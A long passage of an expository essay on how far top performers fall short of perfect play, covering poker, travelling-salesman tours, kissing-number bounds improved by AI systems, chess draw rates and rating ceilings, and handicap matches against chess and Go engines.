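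The clearest result comes from the no-limit version, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. In 2017 the program Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, played 120,000 hands against four specialists in two-player poker and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a large margin. The specialists lost about a fifth as much per hand as someone who folded every hand would. Since nobody has solved no-limit hold'em, their full distance from perfect play could be much larger. Top human players could therefore win substantially more money per hand, even though opponents at a normal table rarely expose this shortfall.

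### Tours drawn by eye

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest route that visits every point on a map once and returns to the start. The number of possible routes grows very fast, from 181,440 for ten points to about 6 × 10^16 for twenty and nearly 3 × 10^196 for 120. Yet people who see the points on a page or screen can draw good routes without calculating anything.

Psychologists have compared the length of these routes with the shortest possible. People's tours are on average about 1% too long for problems with 10 to 20 points, and about 11% too long for problems with 120. In 2006, Matthew Dry and colleagues tested problems with 10 to 120 points and found that the time people take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points. A simple computer method that always goes to the nearest unvisited point produces tours about 25% too long on large random maps. People do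 much better, apparently because they see the overall shape of the set of points and avoid leaving isolated points for the end.

The possible saving therefore grows with the number of addresses. A driver with fifteen addresses would save about 1% of the distance by following a perfect route instead of a typical hand-drawn one, and a driver with 120 would save about 10%. A good program on an ordinary computer can find the best route for 120 points, and prove that it is the best, within seconds. The percentages are averages over volunteers, so professional route planners may do better. They also count only distance, while a real driver has to consider traffic and opening hours.

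### Proving a limit without finding the optimum

For very large maps, even the best programs can't always find the shortest tour, but they can prove that no tour is shorter than a certain length. One way is to draw a circle around each point so that no two circles overlap. Every tour has to reach the centre of each circle and leave again, so it must be at least twice as long as all the radii added together. For four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, each circle can have a radius of 0.5. The radii add up to 2, so every tour has a length of at least 4. The tour around the edge of the square has length 4, so it must be optimal.

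Circles alone can't always prove that a tour is the shortest. If the four points form a rectangle with sides of 1 and 2, the circles give a lower bound of only 4, while the tour around the edge has a length of 6. There is unused space between the two short ends, so the pair of circles at each end can be surrounded with a band 0.5 wide. Any tour has to cross each band at least twice, on the way out and on the way back, which adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 and raises the bound to 6. Programs for large maps use more powerful versions of this idea.

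In 2006 a team that included David Applegate and William Cook proved a tour optimal for 85,900 points from a chip-design problem. Nobody has proved an optimum for a map of 1,904,711 towns and other places around the world, but the best known tour, found by the Danish computer scientist Keld Helsgaun, is less than 0.05% longer than the proven lower bound. Any further improvement would therefore shorten it by less than 0.05%.

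The kissing number problem also has proven limits, but they leave much more room for improvement. It asks how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The answer is six in a plane, as one can check with coins, and twelve in three dimensions. In higher dimensions, a sphere is the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre. Mathematicians describe an arrangement by listing the direction of each touching sphere, and any two directions must be at least 60 degrees apart. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that exact answers are known only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

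An arrangement of spheres is enough to prove a lower bound on the kissing number. In 11 dimensions, the record stood at 582 spheres for about forty years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov reached 592 in 2022 by looking for highly symmetric arrangements. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding system that uses language models to write and improve programs, then found an arrangement of 593. Ganzhinov still thought the bound was "quite weak" and that somebody could push it well beyond 600, according to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*.

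Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, describe a website on which AI agents work on open problems and can read one another's attempts. One agent took an arrangement of 594 spheres that others had almost made to fit and shrank the remaining overlaps until they were tiny. It noticed that the numbers describing the angles between spheres were very close to whole numbers, and rounding them gave an exactly valid arrangement. The same approach worked up to 600 spheres. All the arrangements from 594 to 600 shared a set of 496 directions, which suggested a deeper structure, and a search among related structures produced an arrangement of 604. That was still the record in November 2026, when Kamenetsky (2026), in *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61*, used it to build arrangements in a higher dimension.

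An upper bound needs an argument that covers every possible arrangement. The simplest argument compares areas. Each touching sphere corresponds to a cap on the surface of the central sphere, extending 30 degrees from the point of contact, and these caps can't overlap. In three dimensions, one cap covers about 6.7% of the surface, so at most 14 fit. The true answer is 12, because round caps leave gaps. In 11 dimensions, the same calculation allows about 7,400 spheres. Modern methods also consider how pairs and triples of spheres can fit together, and *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) gives 868 as the best upper bound. According to the paper, better bounds will probably require a harder version of the modern calculation that considers larger groups of spheres at once.

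The kissing number in 11 dimensions is between 604 and 868. The best known arrangement may be optimal, or there may be one with up to 44% more spheres. The maximum is between 2% and 47% higher than Ganzhinov's 592, the best result before AI systems improved on it. The recent run of records suggests that the lower bound had more room to rise than forty years without progress implied, but we can't tell from it how much room is left.

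Records in other dimensions also show how hard it is to recognise an optimum without a proof. In 25 dimensions, Yang and colleagues started from an arrangement of 197,579 spheres and made room for one more by moving a layer of 552 spheres as a rigid block. Their paper describes several arrangements that looked full until the search used a different representation. In *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31*, Takhanov and Yun (2026) similarly rotated one block of spheres relative to the rest, which opened gaps for one or two more spheres in each of four dimensions.

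Even a proven limit may apply to only one method. In 61 dimensions, Kamenetsky built an arrangement of 60,057,914 spheres and showed that his construction could never give more than 60,717,876 with the main component he had, so he had reached 98.9% of that limit. The limit rises whenever somebody finds a better component, as Kamenetsky himself did, and it doesn't apply to other constructions.

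## What draws between top chess players and engines say about the ceiling of chess

Nobody has solved chess from its starting position or proved a useful limit on how well anyone could play it. The usual evidence about its ceiling is that strong players draw with each other more often than weak ones do, as we would expect if chess is a draw with perfect play and the best players are approaching perfect play. Several people have used this trend to estimate a perfect player's rating.

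### How draws rise with strength

Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, thought that a game should end in a draw if both sides played properly. Yet 75% of the 20 games in the 1886 match that made him champion, against Johannes Zukertort, had a winner, according to *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), a chess column in The Spectator. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, less than 25% of the slow games had a winner. The column attributes the drop to greater skill, as modern players make far fewer mistakes.

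Skill can't be the whole explanation, since draw rates also vary between matches played at a similar level. All twelve slow games of Carlsen's 2018 match ended in draws. When Gukesh Dommaraju took the title from Ding Liren in 2024 by 7.5 to 6.5, five of the fourteen games had a winner. According to FIDE (2024), the international chess federation, the final game seemed to be heading for a draw until Ding made a huge mistake on move 55.

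Caution also produces draws. In the 2026 title match between Gukesh and Javokhir Sindarov, the players may not agree to a draw before Black's 40th move. NewsBreak's *Third consecutive draw at 2026 chess world championship* (2026) reports that the first three games were draws anyway. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 8* (2026) reports that Gukesh took some risks in the eighth game, but Sindarov chose an equal endgame over a small advantage, and they agreed to a draw on move 41. A game like this is weak evidence of whether either player could have held a draw against perfect play.

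Correspondence players have days or weeks for each move and may use engines freely. Seventeen of them played in the 32nd world championship between 2020 and 2022. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, counted 119 draws in the 136 games, or 87.5%. But one player lost 13 of his 16 games, and he probably forfeited most of them, according to The Spectator, because they stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions.

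Without his games, 120 remain, and The Spectator counts only one ordinary win among them, in which Sergey Osipov gave up a rook for a bishop and eventually reached an ending with an extra pawn. CCLA's totals imply that four of the 120 games had a winner, at least one because of a clerical slip in entering a move. The draw rate was therefore about 97% by CCLA's totals and 99% by The Spectator's count. It had risen from 75% in the 25th final to 93% in the 30th.

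The champion, Jon Edwards, won two games, one because of the clerical slip and the other against the player who kept forfeiting. He spent thousands of hours trying to win a third and failed. Edwards (2023) still argues, in *Human Champion of Computer Chess*, that engines plan poorly over the long term when the pawn structure is fixed, and that humans supplied the new ideas in his best games. If he is right, his opponents' engines made mistakes that nobody managed to exploit. His results are consistent with this but don't confirm it, because he won neither game by outplaying an engine.

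DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, shows the effect of thinking time more cleanly because both sides are the same player. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, had it play thousands of games at two speeds. Left alone, it would have repeated nearly the same game. For the first ten moves by each side, it therefore chose at random, favouring the moves that its search had examined most. After that it always played its top choice. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* gives these results:

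| Time per move | White wins | Draws | Black wins | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 772 | 8,820 | 409 | 88.2% |
| One minute | 18 | 979 | 3 | 97.9% |

White's average score also fell, from 51.8% to 50.8%. The researchers also trained AlphaZero on nine altered versions of chess, and in all of them, more thinking time led to more draws. In Torpedo chess, where a pawn can advance two squares on any move, the draw rate rose from 72% to 89%. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that all these games, like ordinary chess, may be draws with perfect play, and that some are simply harder to play.

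The study also shows how much a player can concede in chess and still draw. In AlphaZero's games from the King's Gambit, an opening in which White offers a pawn on the second move, Black had a substantial advantage at one second a move, but in preliminary tests with longer thinking, most games still ended in draws. Even when stalemate, normally a draw, counted as a win for the side that forced it, the number of draws fell by only 2.4% at one second a move and 0.8% at one minute, according to the journal version, *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*. This margin is wide enough that two players can both make many small concessions and still draw nearly every game.

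### Engine championships from unbalanced openings

Engines draw so often from the normal starting position that the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) starts its games from risky, unbalanced positions, much as checkers organisers impose openings. Two engines play each opening twice, swapping colours. If the opening is too good for White, each engine wins once, and if it is too balanced, both games are drawn. The most useful openings are close to the border between a draw and a win, where the better engine may win with White and draw with Black, scoring 1.5 out of 2.

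Starting games from unbalanced openings restores decisive results but makes the ratings depend on which openings are chosen. Suppose one engine scores 51% against another from balanced openings and 60% from unbalanced ones. The Elo formula converts the first score into a gap of 7 points and the second into a gap of 70, although the engines are the same. A perfect player's lead over today's engines would depend on the openings in the same way.

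### Regan's bound

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has proposed a limit on how far any player could outperform the best engines. In the lecture notes *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), he calls a strategy "top-class" if it scores at least 25% on average against every possible opponent. He thinks it plausible that the best engines already meet this standard on ordinary hardware, given two hours a game plus thirty seconds a move.

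The engines would have to vary their moves slightly at random. Otherwise an opponent that knew the program could work out in advance where it would make a mistake and steer every game to that position.

An engine that scores 25% against a perfect player is rated about 191 points lower. The Elo formula gives 1 + 10^(D/400) = 4, where D is the rating gap, so D = 400 × log₁₀ 3. Regan rounds this to 200 and concludes that the engine Stockfish 17 is at most 200 points below the ceiling, which means no player could be rated above the 3800s. He treats 3500 to 4000 as a reasonable range for perfect play.

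The bound depends on the assumed 25%. The table shows the results for lower scores, assuming all the engine's points come from draws. The last column also assumes that games last 68 moves, the median length of AlphaZero's games against itself at one minute a move, and that the risk of a losing mistake is the same on every move.

| Engine's score against a perfect player | Draws in 100 games | Rating gap | Losing mistakes per 100 moves |
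|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 191 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 20 | 382 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 2 | 798 | 5.6 |

An engine that makes a losing mistake on one move in a hundred would therefore be top-class, while one that makes them on five or six would be about 800 points below perfect play. We can't tell from games between engines which row is right, because the games don't show how many mistakes went unpunished.

After AlphaZero beat Stockfish, Regan (2017) used a lower score in the blog post *Truth From Zero?*, which assumed that the leading engines, slightly randomised, could score 10–15% against any strategy. TCEC then rated Stockfish at 3226, so this put perfect play at 3500 to 3600. Another rating list, CCRL, rated the same generation of engines above 3400. Switching lists would therefore have raised the estimate by about 200 points, as much as Regan's later bound allows between Stockfish and perfect play.

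He also described his assumption as drawing two or three games in twenty, which would be a score of only 5–7.5%. The gap would then be about 440 to 510 points instead of 300 to 380, so a small change in an unmeasured score can shift the estimated ceiling substantially.

Regan pointed out that an engine could refute his assumption by scoring over 90% against a randomised Stockfish 8. But if engines keep falling short of that score, this shows only that they can't exploit Stockfish's faults that well, and a perfect player might still be able to.

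### Estimates from the quality of moves

Other estimates come from grading moves with an engine. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used the engine Rybka 3 to evaluate the available moves in thousands of human games, then fitted a model of how often players at each rating choose inferior moves.

If a move is worse than the best one by δ pawns, the model gives it a weight of

y = exp(−(δ/s)^c),

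where s and c describe the player. A smaller s means that the player is better at telling good moves from slightly worse ones. If the best move has probability p₀, a move with weight y has probability p₀^(1/y), and all the probabilities must add up to 1. For example, suppose a position has two legal moves, one of them 0.4 pawns worse than the other. With c = 0.5, a player with s = 0.07 finds the better move 84% of the time, and a player with s = 0.16 finds it 75% of the time. Both values of s are within the range that the researchers found in real players. The model also reduces δ when one side is far ahead, because players then care less about small differences in value.

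Regan and Haworth found a smooth relation between ratings and these parameters. In his 2025 notes, Regan estimates the rating of perfect play from two simpler measures, the share of moves that match the engine's first choice and the average value lost per move. He fits a line or curve to human ratings and extends it to the point where a player would appear perfect.

| Data and measure | Rating at the chosen point |
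|---|---|
| 100% agreement with the engine | Above 5000 |
| 75% agreement with the engine | Between 3500 and 4000 |
| No loss of value, July to December 2024, straight line | 3193 |
| No loss of value, January 2025, curve | About 3500 |
| No loss of value, online blitz games | Above 4600 |

Regan prefers the 75% point to the 100% point because, at the search depth he uses, even strong engines pick the same move in only about three out of four positions. He suggests that the blitz figure may correspond to about 3800, since moves are worse in fast games and the website's ratings run at least 200 points higher than FIDE's. These adjustments bring several estimates into his 3500–4000 range, so the range depends partly on his judgement.

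He gives a stronger reason for caution. To save time, he runs the grading engine in a limited mode that plays at about 3100 to 3200. His measurements can distinguish levels of skill up to about 3100, and anything above that needs other evidence. When a much stronger player disagrees with the engine, the engine may count the better move as an error. If a player never seemed to lose value, that would therefore show only that this engine rated no other moves higher. The straight line from late 2024 ends at 3193, close to the engine's own strength, which may not be a coincidence.

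Regan used the engine Komodo to grade ten published games from AlphaZero's 2017 match against Stockfish, all of which AlphaZero won. AlphaZero played Komodo's first choice on 59.5% of its moves, while Stockfish did so on 68.5%. AlphaZero's average error was smaller, at 0.019 pawns a move against 0.027. Regan thought ten games too few to draw conclusions from, and DeepMind had chosen to publish only wins. The games do show that when both players are very strong, the winner can agree with an engine less often than the loser.

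In 2017 Regan thought the trend among human players was clear enough to determine the rating of perfect play, because the line fitted the data almost exactly. However, a close fit among human players is weak evidence about players a thousand points stronger.

### Other estimates of perfect play

Frederic Friedel, co-founder of the chess software company ChessBase, expects that no player will ever exceed an Elo rating of about 4000. In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (2026), he reasons that chess is a draw with perfect play and that a strong enough player can always steer the game to a draw. Much of the article is a conversation with ChatGPT, which also generated the rating curve that levels off at 4000.

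Neither Friedel nor ChatGPT calculates the 4000 figure. Even if chess is a draw with perfect play, a perfect player's rating depends on how often opponents fail to hold the draw. In tic-tac-toe, trained players always hold it, so a perfect player gains no rating advantage over them. If holding the draw in chess takes hundreds of precise decisions, a perfect player could be thousands of points ahead of other players. Friedel's argument supports the idea that a ceiling exists but gives no way to tell where it is.

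Draw rates provide some data for estimating the rating of perfect play. A reader who commented on Friedel's article had put it at about 3800 around 2010, by extending the rise in draws between engines as their ratings rose and games got slower. In the comment, he said 3700 may be more accurate. Jeremy Rutman fitted a straight line to draw rates among humans and engines, and the line reached 100% at about 5240. The two estimates differ by some 1,500 points, partly because they extend different data well beyond the observed range. The trend also need not stay straight, since the draw rate could approach 100% ever more slowly without reaching it at any rating.

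In the computer chess forum post *Max. possible Elo with an balanced book, error-bar ... some logical things!*, Quisinsky estimates the ceiling from the share of points that weaker engines can save by drawing. He estimates from his own experiments that even an engine 800 Elo points weaker would draw often enough from balanced openings to hold a perfect player to about 92.5% of the points. The strongest engine now scores about 83.5% against its opponents, so it can gain only nine more percentage points. With Stockfish 18 rated 3575, he puts the ceiling at 3750 to 3800. Under the Elo formula, however, a rise from 83.5% to 92.5% is worth about 155 points, which would put the ceiling nearer 3730.

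His method has the advantage of using many weaker opponents instead of two nearly equal ones. But he counts the draws that weaker engines get against Stockfish, and a player better than Stockfish might win some of those games.

The safest bounds are far looser. If chess is a draw, every drawn position has at least one legal move that keeps the draw. Shannon estimated that a typical position has 30 legal moves, so a player who moves at random for 40 moves has at least about a 1 in 30^40 chance of holding the draw against a perfect opponent. A draw is worth half a point, so the random player's expected score is at least about 4 × 10^−60. By the Elo formula, the perfect player is then at most about 23,750 points ahead.

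We can tighten this bound by considering a player who picks at random from three sensible moves, at least one of which keeps the draw. The gap between this player and a perfect one shrinks to about 7,750 points. Carlsen would surely beat the random player, whose rating must therefore be below Carlsen's peak of 2882, the highest any human has reached. That puts perfect play below about 10,600. If games last 68 moves instead of 40, the limit rises to nearly 16,000, and a perfect player could lengthen games on purpose. Almost all proposed ceilings are below these limits, but the limits rely on fewer assumptions about engines.

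### Draws that hide mistakes

A draw can mean that neither player made a losing mistake, or that at least one did and the opponent failed to exploit it. Missed mistakes are more likely when both players have the same blind spots, as two copies of one engine do. Suppose each copy makes an average of one losing mistake per game and fails to exploit 99% of the other's. About 98% of their games would be draws, the same share as in AlphaZero's slower games. If the mistakes occur at random, each copy would play only 37% of its games without one. Against a perfect player, it would draw those games and lose the other 63%, scoring about 18%, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 260 Elo points.

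These numbers are invented, but they show that AlphaZero could make many mistakes and still draw as often as it does. In a forum thread about the AlphaZero study, *Chess variants made with help from alpha zero article*, Alayan remarks that neural-network engines draw against themselves unusually often for their strength. Correspondence games are somewhat better evidence, since seventeen people with different hardware and their own ideas spent two years looking for wins. But the players probably relied on similar engines, so they may have missed the same things.

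Draws also narrow rating gaps near the top. A version of AlphaZero that won every decisive game and drew the rest would be about 41 rating points ahead of its opponent at one second a move, and 7 points ahead at one minute a move. To lead by more, it would have to win games that now end in draws. *How strong are computer chess players* (2019), a blog post, describes a hypothetical match with 12 wins, no losses and 123,765 draws. The players' ratings would be almost identical even if one of them were perfect.

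If the winner of that match were perfect, the loser would have almost no room to improve by this measure. But two imperfect engines with the same faults could produce a similar score. Ratings that bunch together at the top could therefore mean that engines are close to perfect play, or only that they can no longer beat each other.

Chess may look closer to its ceiling than other games for the same reason. Regan notes that AlphaZero was rated less than 700 points above the best humans in chess, but more than 1,500 above them in shogi, or Japanese chess. He attributes the difference to how often chess games end in draws. AlphaZero's 28 wins and 72 draws against Stockfish in 2017 looked overwhelming but amounted to only 100 rating points.

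### Perfect players with very different ratings

A player can be perfect and still have an unimpressive rating. Most of White's twenty first moves probably keep the draw, so a player that chose at random among all drawing moves might be as likely to push a rook's pawn one square as to play a standard opening move. It would keep giving up small advantages until only a few moves still held the draw, and then it would find one of them. It would never lose from a drawn position, but it would hardly ever beat a strong engine. If it drew every game, its rating would settle at the average of its opponents' ratings.

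Another perfect player could use Stockfish to choose among the drawing moves. It would make no more errors than the random one but would set its opponents much harder problems, as the improved Nine Men's Morris program did. A perfect player's rating could therefore be close to that of the engines it plays or far above it, depending on how it chooses among drawing moves.

The player with the highest rating might not be perfect. As H. G. Muller pointed out in the thread that Quisinsky started, a player that sets risky traps could gain more from weak opponents than it loses to strong ones. Another user quoted a test of how well different versions of Stockfish exploit copies of themselves that can search only a limited number of positions. Stockfish 10 beat its weakened copies by more than Stockfish 11 beat its own, so it got a higher rating. But Stockfish 11 won when the two played each other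 with equal search budgets, so no single ranking can reproduce both results.

Peter Gerdes, a reader of Regan's 2017 post, argued that a player with unlimited resources who knew Stockfish's settings could simulate every possible game against it and choose a winning one. He thought a rating of 3600 was a reasonable limit for actual chess engines but not for such a player.

Regan's definition already allows for such opponents, because a top-class strategy must score 25% against every strategy, including one built to exploit it. The definition resembles exploitability in poker, and random moves again make a player harder to exploit. This requirement also means that Regan is assuming much more, because an engine might draw half its games against a player that only avoids mistakes but far fewer against one that knows all its weaknesses. Bowling's team calculated Cepheus's result against such an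 opponent, but nobody can do the same for Stockfish.

### Rating gained from extra computing time

If engines were close to the ceiling, extra thinking time should improve their play less and less. Ferreira (2013) tested this by having the engine Houdini 1.5a play 24,000 games against itself at search depths from 6 to 20 plies, where a ply is a move by one side. He compared the other depths with depth 20 and found a gain of about 66 rating points per ply.

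The gain per doubling of computing time depends on how much longer each extra ply takes. If each one roughly doubles the time, the gain per doubling is also about 66 points. Quisinsky's rule of thumb is that quadrupling the time adds 100 points, or 50 per doubling. Expert estimates in Regan and Haworth's paper, which are not measurements, suggest a similar gain of 50 to 100 points for one extra ply. Larry Kaufman, who helped design Rybka 3, thought it would play at about 2750 when searching 14 plies deep, and the researchers put it at 2650 to 2700 at 13 plies.

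Ferreira estimated that Houdini at 20 plies played at about 2894 on the human scale. If every further ply added 66 points, a search of 80 plies, deep enough to reach the end of a 40-move game, would bring it to nearly 6900, which is 3,000 points above Regan's limit. Ferreira's estimate and Regan's limit can both be right only if the gain per ply falls sharply at greater depths. This is likely, since more and more games would end in draws whichever side searched deeper.

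An engine's moves may still be improving even if each doubling of its thinking time adds less to its rating. With a minute a move, it may avoid many mistakes it would make with a second, but its rating rises only if its opponents would have punished those mistakes. Testing engines on endgame positions with known answers, as Haque and colleagues did with Leela Chess Zero, could show whether extra time still improves the moves.

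Ed Felten, a computer scientist, used the history of computer chess to argue against an intelligence explosion. In a post for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, he observed that engine ratings had risen in a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved at a similar pace. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows about a million-fold in thirty years. If designing better machines is like chess, he argued, exponentially better machines would produce only steady improvements in their successors.

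Felten's argument depends on treating rating points as the natural unit of skill. Every 400 points makes the odds ten times better, so an engine whose rating rises by the same amount each year improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Returns are therefore diminishing when measured in rating points but not when measured in odds. Felten says we can't know whether machine design works like chess, though he finds it very plausible that it has similar diminishing returns.

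## How large a handicap humans need against engines in chess and Go

The handicap at which a human scores half the points against an engine shows how much material the engine's better play can make up for, even if the engine wins or draws every normal game. Using a handicap also avoids some of the problems with draws, because an engine that starts a knight down is already losing and has to play much better than its opponent even to draw.

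A human who made no mistakes would win every game after starting a knight ahead. If a grandmaster needs that extra knight just to break even, the grandmaster's mistakes must give away about a knight's worth of advantage in a typical game. The room for improvement is at least this large, since a program better at provoking mistakes could start with even less material.

### An amateur with an extra queen

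*When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong by a player rated about 1100, describes the player's games against Stockfish 14 with several handicaps. The post gives the engine's rating as 3549. When Stockfish played without its queen, the amateur lost only one game in ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the games. Without a rook, it won about twenty games in a row before the amateur drew one, and the amateur's first win came about thirty games later.

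The amateur avoided complications and traded pieces at every chance. On the usual scale, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so when Stockfish played without its queen, the amateur started with 39 points against 30. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, the totals would be 27 and 18. The amateur's lead would grow from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

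The usual scale doesn't explain why a rook helped so much less than two bishops, which are worth only one point more. According to the post, the extra rook stands in the corner for most of the game, so the amateur had to survive the opening on nearly equal terms. Larry Kaufman, who now helps run a set of programs built for odds games, arrived at similar values from their results. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, he counts the f-pawn, which stands beside a central pawn, as 1 and values a knight at 3, a bishop at 3.5, a rook at 4 and a queen at 8 in the starting position. Two bishops would together be worth 7, nearly as much as a queen.

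### Why a stronger engine can be worse at odds

Stockfish searches for the move that does best against the best reply. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against the best replies, so this method is little help in finding the moves that will trouble a human. The engine needs moves like A in the invented ending used earlier to explain perfect play. Move A loses by force, but the opponent in that example usually answers it wrongly.

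The odds programs are versions of Leela Chess Zero. Its developers began with a "contempt" setting, which models the opponent's replies as weaker, then trained networks specially for odds games. In a thread Kaufman started, developer Kolby Mcgowan explains that a Leela network plays a piece down against a network that imitates humans. The two never swap colours, so the new network learns to play from behind with one colour and to predict human moves with the other. Training takes between 100,000 and 500,000 games, and Kaufman thinks it would take millions without a strong starting network.

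The search also needed changing. Suppose Leela can set a trap where the natural reply loses but another reply refutes it. An ordinary search examines both replies at first. Once the refutation turns out to work, the search spends nearly all its time there, gives the trap a low value and drops it, even if most humans would fall for it. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a search that stops adjusting how often it samples each of the opponent's replies after a set number of looks. If seven of the first ten looks went to the natural reply and three to the refutation, the search keeps sampling them in that proportion. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the trap is then worth about 0.7 instead of close to 0.

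Joshi tested both methods at queen odds against the same opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary search, extra computation beyond a certain point made Leela worse at odds games, because its play became more like a normal strong engine's. The developers had therefore been limiting it to about 800 positions a move at queen odds. The new search removed this problem and, according to Joshi, raised the programs' ratings against people online by another 150 points.

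Some critics of the LessWrong experiment blamed Stockfish's results on its lack of training in positions without a queen. Joshi's comparison suggests that Stockfish's assumption of perfect replies hurt it at least as much. Leela's special odds networks seem to have helped too, though the evidence compares matches against different people. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, a Vietnamese newspaper article, reports that Leela lost 3–7 to the grandmaster David Navara at knight odds in March 2024, before it switched to an odds network, and beat the grandmaster Awonder Liang 9.5–4.5 afterwards.

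### Results against masters and grandmasters

The table gives Leela's score first. In the time column, 3+2 means three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move.

| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time for the human | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | 15+10 | 15–3 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, grandmaster | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 60+30 | 3.5–4.5 |
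| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3+2 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3+2 | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166 | 90+30 | 22–9 |
| Queen, while the opponent gives up a knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3+1 | 14–20 |

The Lenderman result comes from *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024). The match was unofficial, but an earlier engine, Komodo, had only 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in its knight-odds matches against grandmasters at that speed. Nakamura is among the best blitz players in the world. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman notes that Nakamura had White in eight of the fourteen rook-odds games, and says he still expected the larger handicap to help Nakamura more than it did. Nakamura had also drawn a match at full queen odds, at an even faster speed.

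Humans do much better with more time. The 17 players in the table met in Jerusalem in November 2025, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares their results with those of the top grandmasters at blitz. Leela scored 71% in Jerusalem, which by the Elo formula puts its performance 155 points above its average opponent, at 2321. At blitz, again without a rook, it performed at 2909. Kaufman says that the quality of human play usually differs by about 500 points between these speeds, so the shorter thinking time would explain most of the nearly 600-point difference. In *Queen for Knight challenge*, a critic replying to Kaufman (2026) objected that blitz results prove nothing because dumb errors are too easy to make at that speed. Blitz results do measure how well people play blitz, but they would exaggerate a grandmaster's shortfall in a slow game.

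Kaufman estimates that in slow games a human needs a rating of about 2400 to break even with Leela Chess Zero at rook odds, and about 2600 at knight odds. The rook-odds estimate is based on 31 games. Leela played at blitz speed on home computers that handled many games at once, and most of its opponents were young players whose ratings probably lagged behind their strength. Players generally had to be very accurate to win. No winner scored below 97% on Lichess's accuracy measure, which compares moves with Stockfish's, and some losers scored over 90%.

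The estimate for knight odds is less certain. Leela won both its knight-odds games in Jerusalem, one against the top-rated player in the field. But Benjamin, rated 2473 at age 60, had beaten it over eight slow games in January 2025. According to VnExpress, he won the first two by keeping the pawns locked together, and he later accepted draws in games where he was ahead. The developers introduced Joshi's search the following month, so the current program might do better against him.

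In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games against Leela, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela scored over 86% against strong opponents in the first 300 games, so Kaufman gave players an extra second per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters still failed before Xiong, whose international blitz rating is over 2700, won the prize. Even Xiong had a losing record on his first day. Leela often played for closed positions where the extra material was hard to use, and its opponents typically needed more than 70 moves to beat it.

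An early version of the same program played at about 2250 on Lichess's rapid scale, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Kaufman now puts the program at about 2800 in blitz. Some of the difference comes from the faster games, but much of it comes from improvements to the program. Human players needed larger handicaps in 2026 than in 2024 even though they hadn't got worse at chess, so the earlier matches had understated how far they fall short of the best possible play.

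### Stones from God

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and the one who controls more of it at the end wins. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. The technology website Live in the Future estimates that two extra stones are worth about 18 points of territory. A comment under Nordic Go Dojo's *Table*, a list of handicap values, cites a 1969 textbook that valued nine stones at about 140 points.

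Go players have long asked how many handicap stones a top professional would need against God, meaning a perfect player. Before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, in 2016, a common answer was three. In the forum thread *DeepMind think AlphaGo can give 2 stones handicap to top* (2016), one player recalls a professional who supposedly said that nobody, not even God, could beat him if he had a four-stone handicap. These estimates were guesses by people who had never played an opponent much stronger than themselves.

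Another player in the thread replied that four stones might be too many for God. A perfect player would see that every move loses, while an omniscient one would also know which tricky moves the professional couldn't handle and so, as in chess, could give a larger handicap. Unlike chess, Go has a points margin, so a program can try to lose by fewer points even when it can't find a winning move. In *SAI*, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) trained a program for the small 9 × 9 board to aim for high scores, which allowed it to play with a handicap and to recover when it was behind.

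After AlphaGo, players could test themselves against a real program instead of imagining a game against God. KataGo, a free program, is now far stronger than any human in even games. The poster who started *Code Name*, a thread about a planned series of handicap matches between professionals and AI, expected the handicap to start at three or four stones, based on games from 2024.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jinseo, received a two-stone handicap in an official match against KataGo. The organisers chose the stones and a time advantage to give both sides roughly equal chances, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He won 2–1, taking the last game by 11.5 points (*World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match*).

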